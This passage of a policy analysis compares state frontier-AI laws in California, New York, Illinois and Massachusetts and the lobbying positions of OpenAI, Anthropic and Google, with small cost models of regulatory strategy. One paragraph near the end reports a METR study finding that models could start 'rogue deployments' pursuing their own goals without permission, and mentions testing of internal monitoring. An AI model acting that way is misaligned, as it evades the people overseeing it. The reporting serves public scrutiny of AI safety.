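The text alone is strong evidence that California's law acted as a ceiling. A majority in each chamber had voted to ban unreasonably dangerous releases, and the governor replaced that ban with California's SB 53, which had no such ban. One of Lapowsky's sources said SB 53 had been meant as a floor and would "suddenly become the ceiling".

SB 53 weakened the RAISE Act by giving opponents a specific alternative and a respectable argument for it, that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. It did not reduce the demand for strict rules, as modest concessions did in the experiments on voluntary programmes. Bores and Gounardes wanted a strict law as much as before. A mild law can therefore weaken a stricter bill even if it persuades none of the bill's supporters.

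On the other reading, SB 53 gave Hochul a text she could sign. The best evidence is the December report by City & State. Its sources thought she would probably veto the bill if the near-copy of SB 53 was her final offer, because legislative leaders would not accept it. Hochul also said in her memo that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). So she probably would not have signed the June bill without a promise of changes.

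That evidence is weak because the sources were predicting what would happen if talks over the California text broke down, not what Hochul would have done if California had never passed a law. Without a California law, she might have asked for a higher damage threshold or smaller fines and left the release ban in place. The veto threat also helped her in the negotiations, whether or not she would have carried it out.

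No public document shows what Hochul would have done without SB 53. The closest comparison is Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill, which he rejected even though no state had a milder frontier law for him to copy. His veto makes one in New York more plausible, but it is a single decision by a different governor about a different bill.

Even if the deal prevented a veto, it saved fairly little, because California's law already bound the same large companies. In a hypothetical example, the June bill would have added 60 units of protection to California's law, and the final version adds 10. If refusing the deal would have left Hochul to sign or veto the June bill, legislators did better to accept as long as her chance of signing was below 10/60, or about 17%. If the final version adds 20 units, the threshold is 33%. Which example is closer to the truth will depend largely on the new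 office's rules.

Some people would not object to losing these provisions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against detailed technical requirements, but it applies less well to the June bill's release ban, because a court could apply a broad standard such as "unreasonable risk" to each new generation of models. However, companies would not have known in advance what a court would accept, so Hochul's complaint about specificity was reasonable on this point.

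SB 53 probably weakened New York's law, but it was more a starting point for bargaining than a fixed limit. Legislators had to win back each stricter provision separately, and they succeeded with the deadline and the regulator but not with the release ban. There is no public evidence that Anthropic asked Hochul to copy SB 53. Still, whatever the company intended, its endorsement may have helped SB 53 pass and so contributed to the weaker law in New York.

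Bores said the deal had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Illinois, the next state to legislate, is better evidence for this than New York. Its legislators used nearly the same definitions and requirements but added compulsory third-party audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

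## Illinois: a liability shield, an audit bill and the law that passed

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in the Illinois Senate. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes if they published certain safety documents. Anthropic opposed that bill and supported SB 3261, which would have required annual audits and banned unreasonably dangerous releases. Legislators passed neither, and both companies then endorsed a third bill, SB 315, which became law in July. The same legislature considered all three bills within a few months, so the companies' choices are easier to compare here than in California or New York.

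### What SB 3444 offered developers

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February. The bill would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release.

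Critical harm meant much the same as in New York's June 2025 bill. It covered at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled, either through a weapon of mass destruction or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol had to include only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, and the developer could redact trade secrets. A developer that stopped monitoring its model after release, contrary to its own protocol, would apparently have kept its protection. A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework, so a company already following California's SB 53 might have gained the shield without doing anything new.

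A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU Code or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had asked California to accept the same alternatives in an August 2025 letter. Illinois's federal option was stricter than the one in his letter, because the agency had to get access to the models and permission to publish information about its evaluations of released models.

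The most valuable part of the shield was its protection against negligence claims. Roughly, a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and reckless if it knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected damage, so a developer that would have to pay for the disaster should buy it. With the shield, the developer would have to pay only if a court found that skipping the safeguard was reckless.

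In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), law professor Anat Lior said that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

OpenAI sent Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, to testify for the bill. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, she warned that inconsistent state rules could create friction without making AI much safer. A company spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

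These are reasons for a common set of rules, but they don't explain why developers needed protection from negligence claims. A better argument for a shield is that a developer cannot control everyone who uses its model, and fear of ruinous damages might keep a useful product off the market. The United States has a special liability scheme for nuclear accidents, but nuclear companies also fund insurance pools, which paid out about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. SB 3444 included no such fund, and no regulator would have checked whether a developer's documents were accurate.

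SB 3444 is the clearest case so far of a transparency rule offered in exchange for protection from liability. In the economic model from the first section, a developer accepts the cost of a mild law in the hope of making a strict one less likely. But a liability shield can be worth more to the developer than complying with the transparency rule costs. Suppose the bill's net benefit to the developer is 5, and a strict law that would cost it 100 and replace the shield has a 20% chance of passing. The developer's expected cost is then 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 100 = 16, compared with 20 without the bill. The developer gains 4 even though the strict law is as likely as before, so its support for such a bill is very weak evidence that it is willing to accept regulation.

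The bill would have limited the courts' power to make developers pay for a disaster. Legislators could still have added duties later, and the bill would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

### Anthropic's opposition and SB 3261

Anthropic publicly opposed SB 3444 in April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency laws should ensure accountability and not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The company was opposing a shield that would have covered and benefited it too.

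However, the bill was already in trouble. Cunningham told Politico that month that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, as PPC Land reported. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes AI safety laws, said 90% of people in its Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. If Anthropic expected the shield to fail anyway, it gave up little by opposing the bill.

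Anthropic's support for SB 3261 is better evidence. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, had much in common with SB 53 but included several heavier duties. It banned large developers from using or deploying a model if doing so would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. New York's June 2025 bill had contained a similar ban, and Anthropic had not publicly asked Governor Hochul to sign that bill.

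SB 3261 also required an annual audit of each large frontier developer. The auditor had to report whether the company had followed its safety plan, where the plan was too vague to check, and whether any of its statements might be false or misleading. Requiring the auditor to report vagueness was a good idea, because a company can avoid breaking its own rules by writing them loosely.

Large chatbot providers had to publish plans for protecting children from physical injury and severe emotional distress. The text also required risk summaries and incident reports, with penalties for violating these duties. It did not make developers liable if their models caused a child such harm, although Munis reported that it did. The audits applied only to frontier developers.

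The *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, a 2025 Illinois bill, had already proposed annual audits and public risk assessments every 90 days, so the audit idea did not originate with Anthropic. Still, Anthropic chose the stricter of the two bills. Under the invented likelihoods from the first section, that choice raises an observer's confidence from 50% to 86% that the company was not forestalling. If forestallers often back strict bills they expect to fail, confidence rises only to 67%. The lower figure fits the release ban, which neither California nor New York had enacted, but the audits had a real chance of passing and soon became law.

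### From three bills to SB 315

A milder bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), would have required safety frameworks and incident reports but no audits. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315 took its title and basic structure from SB 3312 and added an audit requirement like the one in SB 3261. SB 315's House sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, had earlier introduced *HB4705*, the companion to SB 3261.

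Legislators announced SB 315 on 13 May as part of an eight-bill package. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that they modelled it on the California and New York laws, and that industry lobbyists had urged them to help create a "de facto" national standard. On 22 May the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 on 27 May. Only five senators, all Republicans, had opposed it, according to the Daily Herald. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

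| Issue | SB 3444 (OpenAI's choice) | SB 3261 (Anthropic's choice) | SB 315 (the law) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plan | A condition of the liability shield | Compulsory | Compulsory from 2028 |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable catastrophic risk | No ban | Banned | No ban |
| Audit of large developers | None | Annual | Annual from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
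| Theft of model weights | No duty to report | Developers must report every case | Developers must report it if someone dies or is injured |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | None stated | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Lawsuits over critical harms | Only for intentional or reckless conduct | No shield | No shield |

SB 315 covers the same large companies as the California law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

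Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it can forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

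The audit covers the company's procedures, not the model itself. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Wisor said companies would probably be able to use large accounting firms such as Deloitte, or perhaps specialist groups such as METR, which tests AI models. An accounting firm can check whether people followed a procedure, but a specialist is more likely to notice that the procedure was a poor test of the model.

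SB 315 leaves out SB 3261's release ban, its child-protection duties and the attorney general's power to update key definitions. It no longer expressly requires the auditor to point out vague promises. State officials can ask only for a redacted audit report, whereas SB 3261 would have let the attorney general read the full version. SB 315 uses California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. SB 3261 would have covered any loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt, and so might have included some of the hacking incidents of summer 2026.

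It is unclear who asked for these cuts. The request for a national standard may explain some of them, because the California and New York laws also lacked the release ban and used the narrow definition. But legislators kept the audit requirement, even though it departed from those laws.

Legislators also rejected the liability shield. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* preserves existing legal duties and remedies. SB 315 does not give victims a new right to sue, but they can still sue for negligence, and a published audit might help them prove their case.

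### The trade associations' case against audits

Google and Meta do not appear to have taken public positions on SB 315 in their own names. Trade associations including CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed it. Google and Meta both belong to CCIA, and Chamber of Progress lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as partners. On the day of the House vote, Chamber of Progress asked legislators to reject the bill. The group's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, told WIRED that the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors" in a regime that was "all liability and no standards".

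NetChoice, another trade association, also objected to the timing. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, called the audit requirement an impossible obligation on an unrealistic timeline. The associations' concern about standards was reasonable, because the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" ones and frontier AI has no equivalent of the long-established rules for financial accounts. But developers and auditors had about 18 months from the signing to prepare, and the July version of SB 53 would not have required audits until 2030. Kovacevich exaggerated the liability, since only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $3 million per violation.

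NetChoice (2026) also objected to the vague phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The phrase appears in SB 3261 but not in the version of SB 315 that the Senate passed, so part of the testimony addressed a duty that legislators had already left out.

Investors and executives with ties to OpenAI funded groups on both sides of SB 315. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill. Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz had funded Leading the Future, whose advocacy arm, Build American AI, expressed support only after the bill had passed. OpenAI had endorsed it earlier, when support was more useful to the bill's sponsors.

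### OpenAI's change of position

Lehane told WIRED that OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield. This is hard to believe, because the bill required the protocol and the transparency report only as conditions for getting the shield. Without the shield, it would have had almost no effect. An OpenAI employee had also testified for the bill, and it included the same two alternative routes to compliance that Lehane had proposed in California.

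OpenAI's statement to Politico in April, before SB 315 appeared, partly supports Lehane. The company said it wanted a consistent safety framework in Illinois with penalties like those in California and New York, which SB 3444 lacked. It may have wanted any bill that could include its framework, and either given too little thought to the liability shield or expected legislators to remove it. Even so, it backed a bill that would mainly have protected it from negligence claims by people it harmed.

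Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that the company had seen "which way the wind is blowing". The timing supports this. By mid-April the shield's own sponsor expected it to fail, and in May OpenAI shifted its backing to a bill with strong support. A company gives up as little by endorsing a bill that is almost certain to pass as by endorsing a hopeless one. But the unanimous House vote came after the endorsements and may partly have resulted from them. OpenAI could also have stayed neutral, as it had on SB 53.

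OpenAI's later conduct suggests that its view of audits did change. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed independent audits among the duties that a federal law should impose. OpenAI could have praised the Illinois law and still asked Congress to require only disclosure. By asking for audits nationally, it gave up part of what it could have gained from a weaker federal law. This request is weaker evidence than support for a strict bill whose passage was uncertain, because audits were already due to start in Illinois and a national rule would also bind competitors.

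There is no comparable sign that OpenAI changed its mind about uniformity. It had backed SB 3444 as a step towards harmonised rules, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) quotes a statement in which it praised SB 315 as part of a "de facto national framework". OpenAI calls this strategy reverse federalism. The best explanation is that OpenAI wanted one set of rules all along, hoped in April that they would be very favourable, and accepted audits once it was clear that Illinois would not grant a liability shield.

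Anthropic's position had to change less because it already supported an audit bill. It said it was the first AI company to back SB 315, which is consistent with Dario Amodei's later statement that Anthropic had helped pass a stronger law in Illinois. It does not appear to have objected publicly to the removal of the release ban.

### Whether each law leads to a stronger one

In its article on the bill's passage, Transformer argued that each state law strengthens the case for the next. Once Illinois requires audits, safety advocates have less reason to give up state rules in exchange for a federal law that doesn't require them, and other states can build on the Illinois requirement. Wisor made the same argument about bargaining power. Transformer named accreditation of auditors, safety standards and compulsory outside evaluation of models as possible next steps.

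Illinois provides some support for this. An audit requirement had failed in California in 2025, and legislators had dropped an earlier outside-evaluation requirement from New York's bill. In 2026, Illinois adopted New York's 72-hour deadline and added audits, although a version without them was available in SB 3312. SB 315 also lets a developer comply by following a federal law only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those in SB 315. California's corresponding clause covers only incident reporting. Congress could still override the Illinois law, but would have to do so openly.

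The sequence alone does not prove that the earlier laws caused the later one. Illinois legislators had proposed audits in 2025 without waiting to see how SB 53 worked. Public concern had also grown by the time they voted. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and CSIS described the White House as significantly more concerned afterwards. Legislators might have required audits that spring even if California had never acted. But the earlier laws probably made the requirement easier to pass, because sponsors could present an audit as one addition to rules that companies already accepted.

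The opposite argument is that each law becomes the limit for the next. The release ban and the wider definition of an incident both failed again in Illinois, and the text that replaced them came largely from California. CSIS found that across the states, too, the strictest bills failed and more modest ones passed. The law firm Akerman suggested that SB 315 could become the national baseline if Congress did not act. Companies may then treat anything beyond disclosure and audits as a departure from the agreed standard.

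OpenAI began to do this nine days after Pritzker signed the law. Lehane wrote that the three state laws contained the essential elements of a national standard, and that going further risked "policy creep". He also warned against "mission creep", meaning states managing national security risks or conducting highly technical reviews. He argued reasonably that federal testers have more expertise and better access to classified information. But if states followed his advice, they would give up the chance to require outside evaluation before any federal law did.

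After the House vote, by contrast, Anthropic's Fernandez said the company hoped other states and the federal government would "build on" the law, Rewind 93.5 reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also urged other states to go further.

In Illinois, the earlier laws made it easier to add audits and probably made it harder to pass a release ban. Audits fitted the existing structure because they checked promises that companies already had to publish. A release ban would have let a court decide that a company's promises were not good enough. Compulsory outside evaluation falls somewhere between the two, and when Massachusetts legislators proposed it, OpenAI recommended the Illinois law as a model instead.

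## Massachusetts: Anthropic against OpenAI and Google on independent evaluation

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate voted to make large AI developers hire outsiders to test their models for catastrophic risk several times a year. No US state had required this before. Anthropic supported the provision, and OpenAI and Google opposed it. Three days before the vote, OpenAI had endorsed a milder version. Legislators could have passed either version, so the companies had to choose between a mild mandate and a strict one.

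### The versions of the bill

Some news reports say the tests would take place every six months and others say every four, because legislators wrote two versions. In the House, Representative Cusack's *Amendment #166 to H5562* required an evaluation at least every 180 days. In the Senate, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment that Senator Rush offered on 23 July, required one at least every 120 days. The House left frontier AI out of the bill it passed, so the Senate's 120 days is the interval now under negotiation.

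The Senate started with a milder bill, which the Massachusetts Legislature published on 16 July. It took its title and much of its wording from California's SB 53, and it required safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports, but no audits or outside evaluations. According to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026), the bill would have left third-party audits for a commission to consider. Rush's amendment made both audits and outside evaluations compulsory.

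| Issue | House amendment | Senate text of 16 July | Senate text after Rush's amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluation of models | Every 180 days, from July 2027 | None | Every 120 days, from January 2027 |
| Audit of compliance | Annual, from July 2027 | None | Annual, from January 2027 |
| Developer's public report on overall risk | Every 180 days | None | Every 180 days |
| Companies with the main duties | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
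| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Evaluators taking a job with the developer | Banned for one year | No rule | No rule |

The House amendment was better designed in some respects. Its spending test would have covered the heavily funded start-ups that New York's law largely exempts. The one-year wait would have made it harder for a developer to reward a friendly evaluator with a job.

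Even the Senate's mild text was stricter than SB 53 about which incidents developers must report. Developers would have had to report any theft of model weights, and any loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone was hurt, so the text might have covered some of the hacking incidents of summer 2026. But it gave developers 15 days to report, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

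### What an evaluator would do

Under the Senate's provision, a large developer would publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its released models and of any more capable models it uses only internally. The report would have to give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. Within 30 days of publishing it, the developer would have to engage an independent evaluator.

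The evaluator would then make its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk and of the models' ability to automate AI research. It would also check whether the developer's report was rigorous in its analysis and appropriately redacted, and would have to state whether it disagreed with any of the report's claims. The developer would have to give the evaluator unredacted documents, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would have to publish its findings within 30 days of delivering them to the developer, with redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets or security.

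An auditor in Illinois checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan, while a Massachusetts evaluator would check whether the developer was right about the danger. The duty to publish disagreements is the most valuable part of the provision, because if a company played down a risk, an evaluator who had seen the same evidence would publicly contradict the company.

The developer would still choose its evaluator and normally pay it. The evaluator could not depend on the developer financially, and its payment could not depend on the result. It would also have to certify its independence to the attorney general and disclose its funding. These safeguards are sensible, but a developer could pick the most lenient group that qualifies.

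The Senate's enforcement clause also has no express penalty for failing to conduct an independent evaluation. The House amendment listed this violation, but Rush's amendment did not add it to the Senate's clause. The clause does penalize failing to publish required documents, making false statements, failing to report incidents and breaking the developer's own framework. The attorney general could argue that a developer without an evaluation had failed to publish the required link to the evaluator's report, but listing the violation expressly would be safer.

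*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the state also could not use the findings to halt AI development. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which supports the provision, told GBH that some government official should eventually have the power to block unsafe behaviour, and that no state bill then included this. The Senate's provision was the strictest option under consideration in Massachusetts, but milder than the release bans that legislators had dropped in New York and Illinois.

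### How the companies took sides

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that Anthropic had endorsed the version with six-monthly tests weeks before OpenAI took a position. That version appears to be the House amendment. Anthropic still supported the requirement when the Senate shortened the interval between tests.

Anthropic also paid for a poll of 1,264 registered voters, which ran from 23 June to 1 July. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) found that 75% supported the proposed AI rules and 13% opposed them. However, none of the nine requirements in the published summary mentioned outside evaluators. They included safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and fines, most of which were also in the milder Senate text. The poll is therefore good evidence that voters wanted some law, but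 not that they preferred the strict version.

OpenAI endorsed a milder version on 21 July, presumably the Senate's text of 16 July, which was about to come up for debate. Axios reported that the version OpenAI endorsed had neither the testing requirement nor the attorney general's power to sue. But the Senate text let the attorney general sue for penalties, so either Axios was wrong on that point or OpenAI had endorsed a different draft.

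After the Senate passed the stricter version, OpenAI asked legislators to replace it. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and to Senator Barry Finegold on 18 and 19 August. In the letters, OpenAI recommended an annual third-party audit like the one in Illinois.

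If OpenAI had endorsed the 16 July text, then within a month it went from accepting a Massachusetts law without audits to accepting one with them. A company trying to forestall regulation would also concede more as the threat of regulation grew. But the August letters offered Massachusetts nothing that OpenAI hadn't already accepted in Illinois and in its proposals to Congress.

### Anthropic's arguments

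Anthropic argued mainly that states should act because Congress had not. Beauclarine Thomas, who works on its relations with state governments, told GBH that the real choice was between state action and "no action". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, her colleague Cesar Fernandez said the Senate's version would raise safety standards while letting innovation continue. He also called it the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country.

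Thomas's argument is a good reason for a state law, but it supports the mild text as much as the strict one. Fernandez's claim about innovation is plausible because the provision does not let anyone stop a release. A better argument for the strict text is that only an outside evaluation checks the developer's own judgment of the danger.

### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI's most general objection was that states should have matching laws. It warned of "fragmented oversight" in its letters, and Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." But a developer can comply with both the Massachusetts and Illinois laws, and the Senate's audit requirement closely resembles Illinois's. The developer could also use one evaluation in every state, since it sells the same models in each. The objection would be strong if Massachusetts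 required something that Illinois forbade.

Fragmentation would become a serious problem if several states required separate evaluations on different schedules and approved different evaluators. They could avoid this by accepting one another's reports. Other states could also achieve uniformity by copying Massachusetts, so the need for uniformity is not a reason to prefer the Illinois standard.

OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators fear. Such delay can do harm when defenders need a model to find flaws before attackers do. But Rush's amendment requires evaluations on a schedule, not before each release, so a developer could release a model before the evaluator starts work. The evaluations could still cause some delay, because they take up safety staff's time and a developer might postpone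 a release to avoid a bad report.

OpenAI's acceptance of the EU Code of Practice weakens this objection. The Code normally requires outside evaluators to test a new flagship model before it goes on the market, so it is more likely to delay a release than the Massachusetts provision is. However, the Massachusetts reports would be public, while the Code's full reports go to a regulator. OpenAI may have had more reason to dislike publication than delay, although it did not say so.

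Fowler compared an Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, which checks things like brake lights and windshield wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The comparison is fair about how much deeper an evaluation goes, but it overstates the disruption, because a model can stay in service while evaluators test it.

Finally, OpenAI wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments, as Lehane had argued in July. Federal testers have access to classified information, which matters most for nuclear and biological risks, where a private evaluator may not know which details are dangerous. But under the Senate's provision, Massachusetts officials would only set standards for the private evaluators who conduct the tests, and federal experts could still test the same models.

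### Are standards and evaluators ready?

Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so both the results and companies' compliance would be uncertain. The results would certainly be hard to compare, because two competent evaluators could use different tests and disagree about whether a model poses a serious risk.

Uncertain compliance is a smaller problem because a developer would only have to hire an independent evaluator, provide access and link to the report. It would comply even if the evaluator reached a damning conclusion. The lack of standards may harm the public more than Google, since it would make a lenient evaluator harder to identify.

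The timetable in the Senate's provision strengthens Google's objection. The attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to publish qualification standards for evaluators, but the duty to hire them would begin on 1 January 2027. If the 120 days run from that date, developers would need a first evaluation by about 1 May. Their first risk reports would not be due until 180 days after the act took effect, so an evaluator might have to review a report that did not yet exist. Negotiators could fix this by choosing a later start date, as the House amendment did.

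The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the trade associations' similar objection to Illinois's audits weak, pointing first to that law's effective date. This reply is less convincing for Massachusetts, which would give companies and evaluators almost no time to prepare.

Capacity is another difficulty. If the law covered six developers, and each needed at least three evaluations a year, each covering the same three types of catastrophic risk as SB 53, evaluators would have to do at least 54 risk assessments a year. A group that is good at testing whether a model can escape control may know little about biology, so Rush's amendment sensibly lets a developer divide the work among several evaluators.

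Some evaluators are already doing similar work. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a study by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in close collaboration with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which a model pursues its own goals without permission. Outsiders can therefore publish an unflattering conclusion about several leading developers even without agreed standards. But all four companies chose to cooperate, and a single study is easier to arrange than three evaluations a year.

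Money is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to several companies' unreleased models would be an attractive target. The Senate's provision should reduce this risk because it lets developers impose reasonable security rules, such as requiring evaluators to work on the developer's premises.

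Evaluators are ready to do some of this work, but probably not all of it from January 2027. A later start would address much of Google's objection while keeping the requirement. OpenAI's proposed annual audit would remove the evaluations, which goes further than concerns about readiness justify.

### OpenAI's support for four California bills

OpenAI was willing to support some new state laws. On 9 September, three weeks after its letters to Massachusetts, it endorsed four California bills. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that the bills would create a framework for independent AI safety assessments, set standards for AI auditors, protect children who use companion chatbots, and require models to follow federal screening standards against biological threats.

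The Washington Examiner's description does not make clear whether the framework requires developers to undergo assessments. If the assessments are voluntary, the endorsement fits OpenAI's position in Massachusetts, because a developer could decide when to let evaluators in. If they are compulsory, OpenAI had accepted the principle it opposed in Massachusetts, and its real disagreement there was about frequency, publication or the lack of standards.

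The bill on auditors would help to answer Google's complaint, since audits and evaluations are more useful when someone has defined who is competent to do them. OpenAI's support for the bill is somewhat at odds with its case for uniform state laws, since the bill would add further rules in a single state.

When OpenAI endorsed the four bills, they were already awaiting Governor Newsom's action, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (2026), so its support could affect his decision but not their passage through the legislature. OpenAI had taken at least one position slightly earlier, writing to Newsom on 28 August in support of SB 1119, a bill on children and companion chatbots that was probably one of the four (OpenAI, 2026). In the letter, OpenAI says the bill builds on safety measures it already supported and used in its products, so the letter is weak evidence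 that OpenAI conceded much.

The bills on assessments and auditors are more relevant to frontier safety. OpenAI's support for them makes it less likely that the company objected to outside scrutiny in general. But that support does not outweigh its opposition in Massachusetts, where it had a clear chance to accept compulsory, public and frequent evaluation and asked legislators for something weaker.

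### A bill stuck in negotiations

The AI provisions are a small part of a large economic development bill. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House passed its version 148 to 2 on 8 July. *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026) reports that the Senate approved its own just after midnight on 24 July, along with $575.4 million in borrowing and a controversial change to a tax rebate law. The Massachusetts Legislature lists *Amendment S.3228* (2026) as the amended July text.

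On 30 July, each chamber appointed three members to a conference committee to negotiate a common version. The senators include Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, and his presence improves the chances that they will stay in the bill. But the House negotiators have no AI rules of their own to defend, and Governor Maura Healey did not include any in her original proposal. Ryan reported that Healey was also trying to attract AI companies to the state.

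Any bill that does not reach Healey by 5 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Lisinski (2026), in *Lower your expectations*, reported on 17 November that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, did not expect legislators to finish all 13 bills then in negotiation. The economic development bill was still unfinished on 3 December. Mendelsohn reports that one of its House negotiators, Aaron Michlewitz, was also unsure that every bill would pass, while Senator Michael Rodrigues was optimistic. Lisinski (2026), in *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest*, found the same uncertainty about the legislature's remaining business.

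The AI provisions could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a dispute over taxes, or pass because negotiators want the rest of the package. A final bill that contains an Illinois-style audit but no evaluations would be stronger evidence that OpenAI's letters had an effect, though House members might have reached the same compromise without the letters.

### What Anthropic's support proves

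Anthropic was already doing part of what the Senate's provision requires. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed one part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. For the review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) also described an exercise in which it looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic has since announced that it is giving a METR team employee-like access.

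The provision would still add substantially to what Anthropic already does. METR reviewed one section of a report, whereas an evaluator would have to assess every type of catastrophic risk. Anthropic could not skip an evaluation when it was busy, or stop inviting evaluators after a damaging one. It would also need an annual audit. Anthropic's endorsement therefore passes the first of the five tests more clearly than its endorsement of SB 53 did, although the law would require less change at Anthropic than at a developer that has no arrangements with outside evaluators.

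That difference also makes a commercial motive possible, since Anthropic might benefit if competitors had to build from scratch what it already had. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had worked with METR too, so the gap may be too small for the rule to raise Anthropic's profit.

Public evaluations also pose a risk to a company trying to forestall stricter laws, because they can produce evidence that persuades legislators to pass them. Suppose an evaluation law costs a developer 5, and a strict law that would replace it costs 100 and has a 20% chance of passing. If alarming reports raise that chance to 30%, the developer's expected cost rises from 20 without the evaluation law to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 33.5 with it. Most of the increase comes from the higher chance of the strict law. A company trying to forestall stricter laws should therefore oppose an evaluation law even if it could comply cheaply.

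A developer loses less by endorsing the law than it would if the law passed. In the same example, the law leaves the developer 13.5 worse off. If the developer's support raises the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, its expected loss from endorsing is 1.35, which good publicity could offset. If its support raises the chance by 30 points, the expected loss is about 4.

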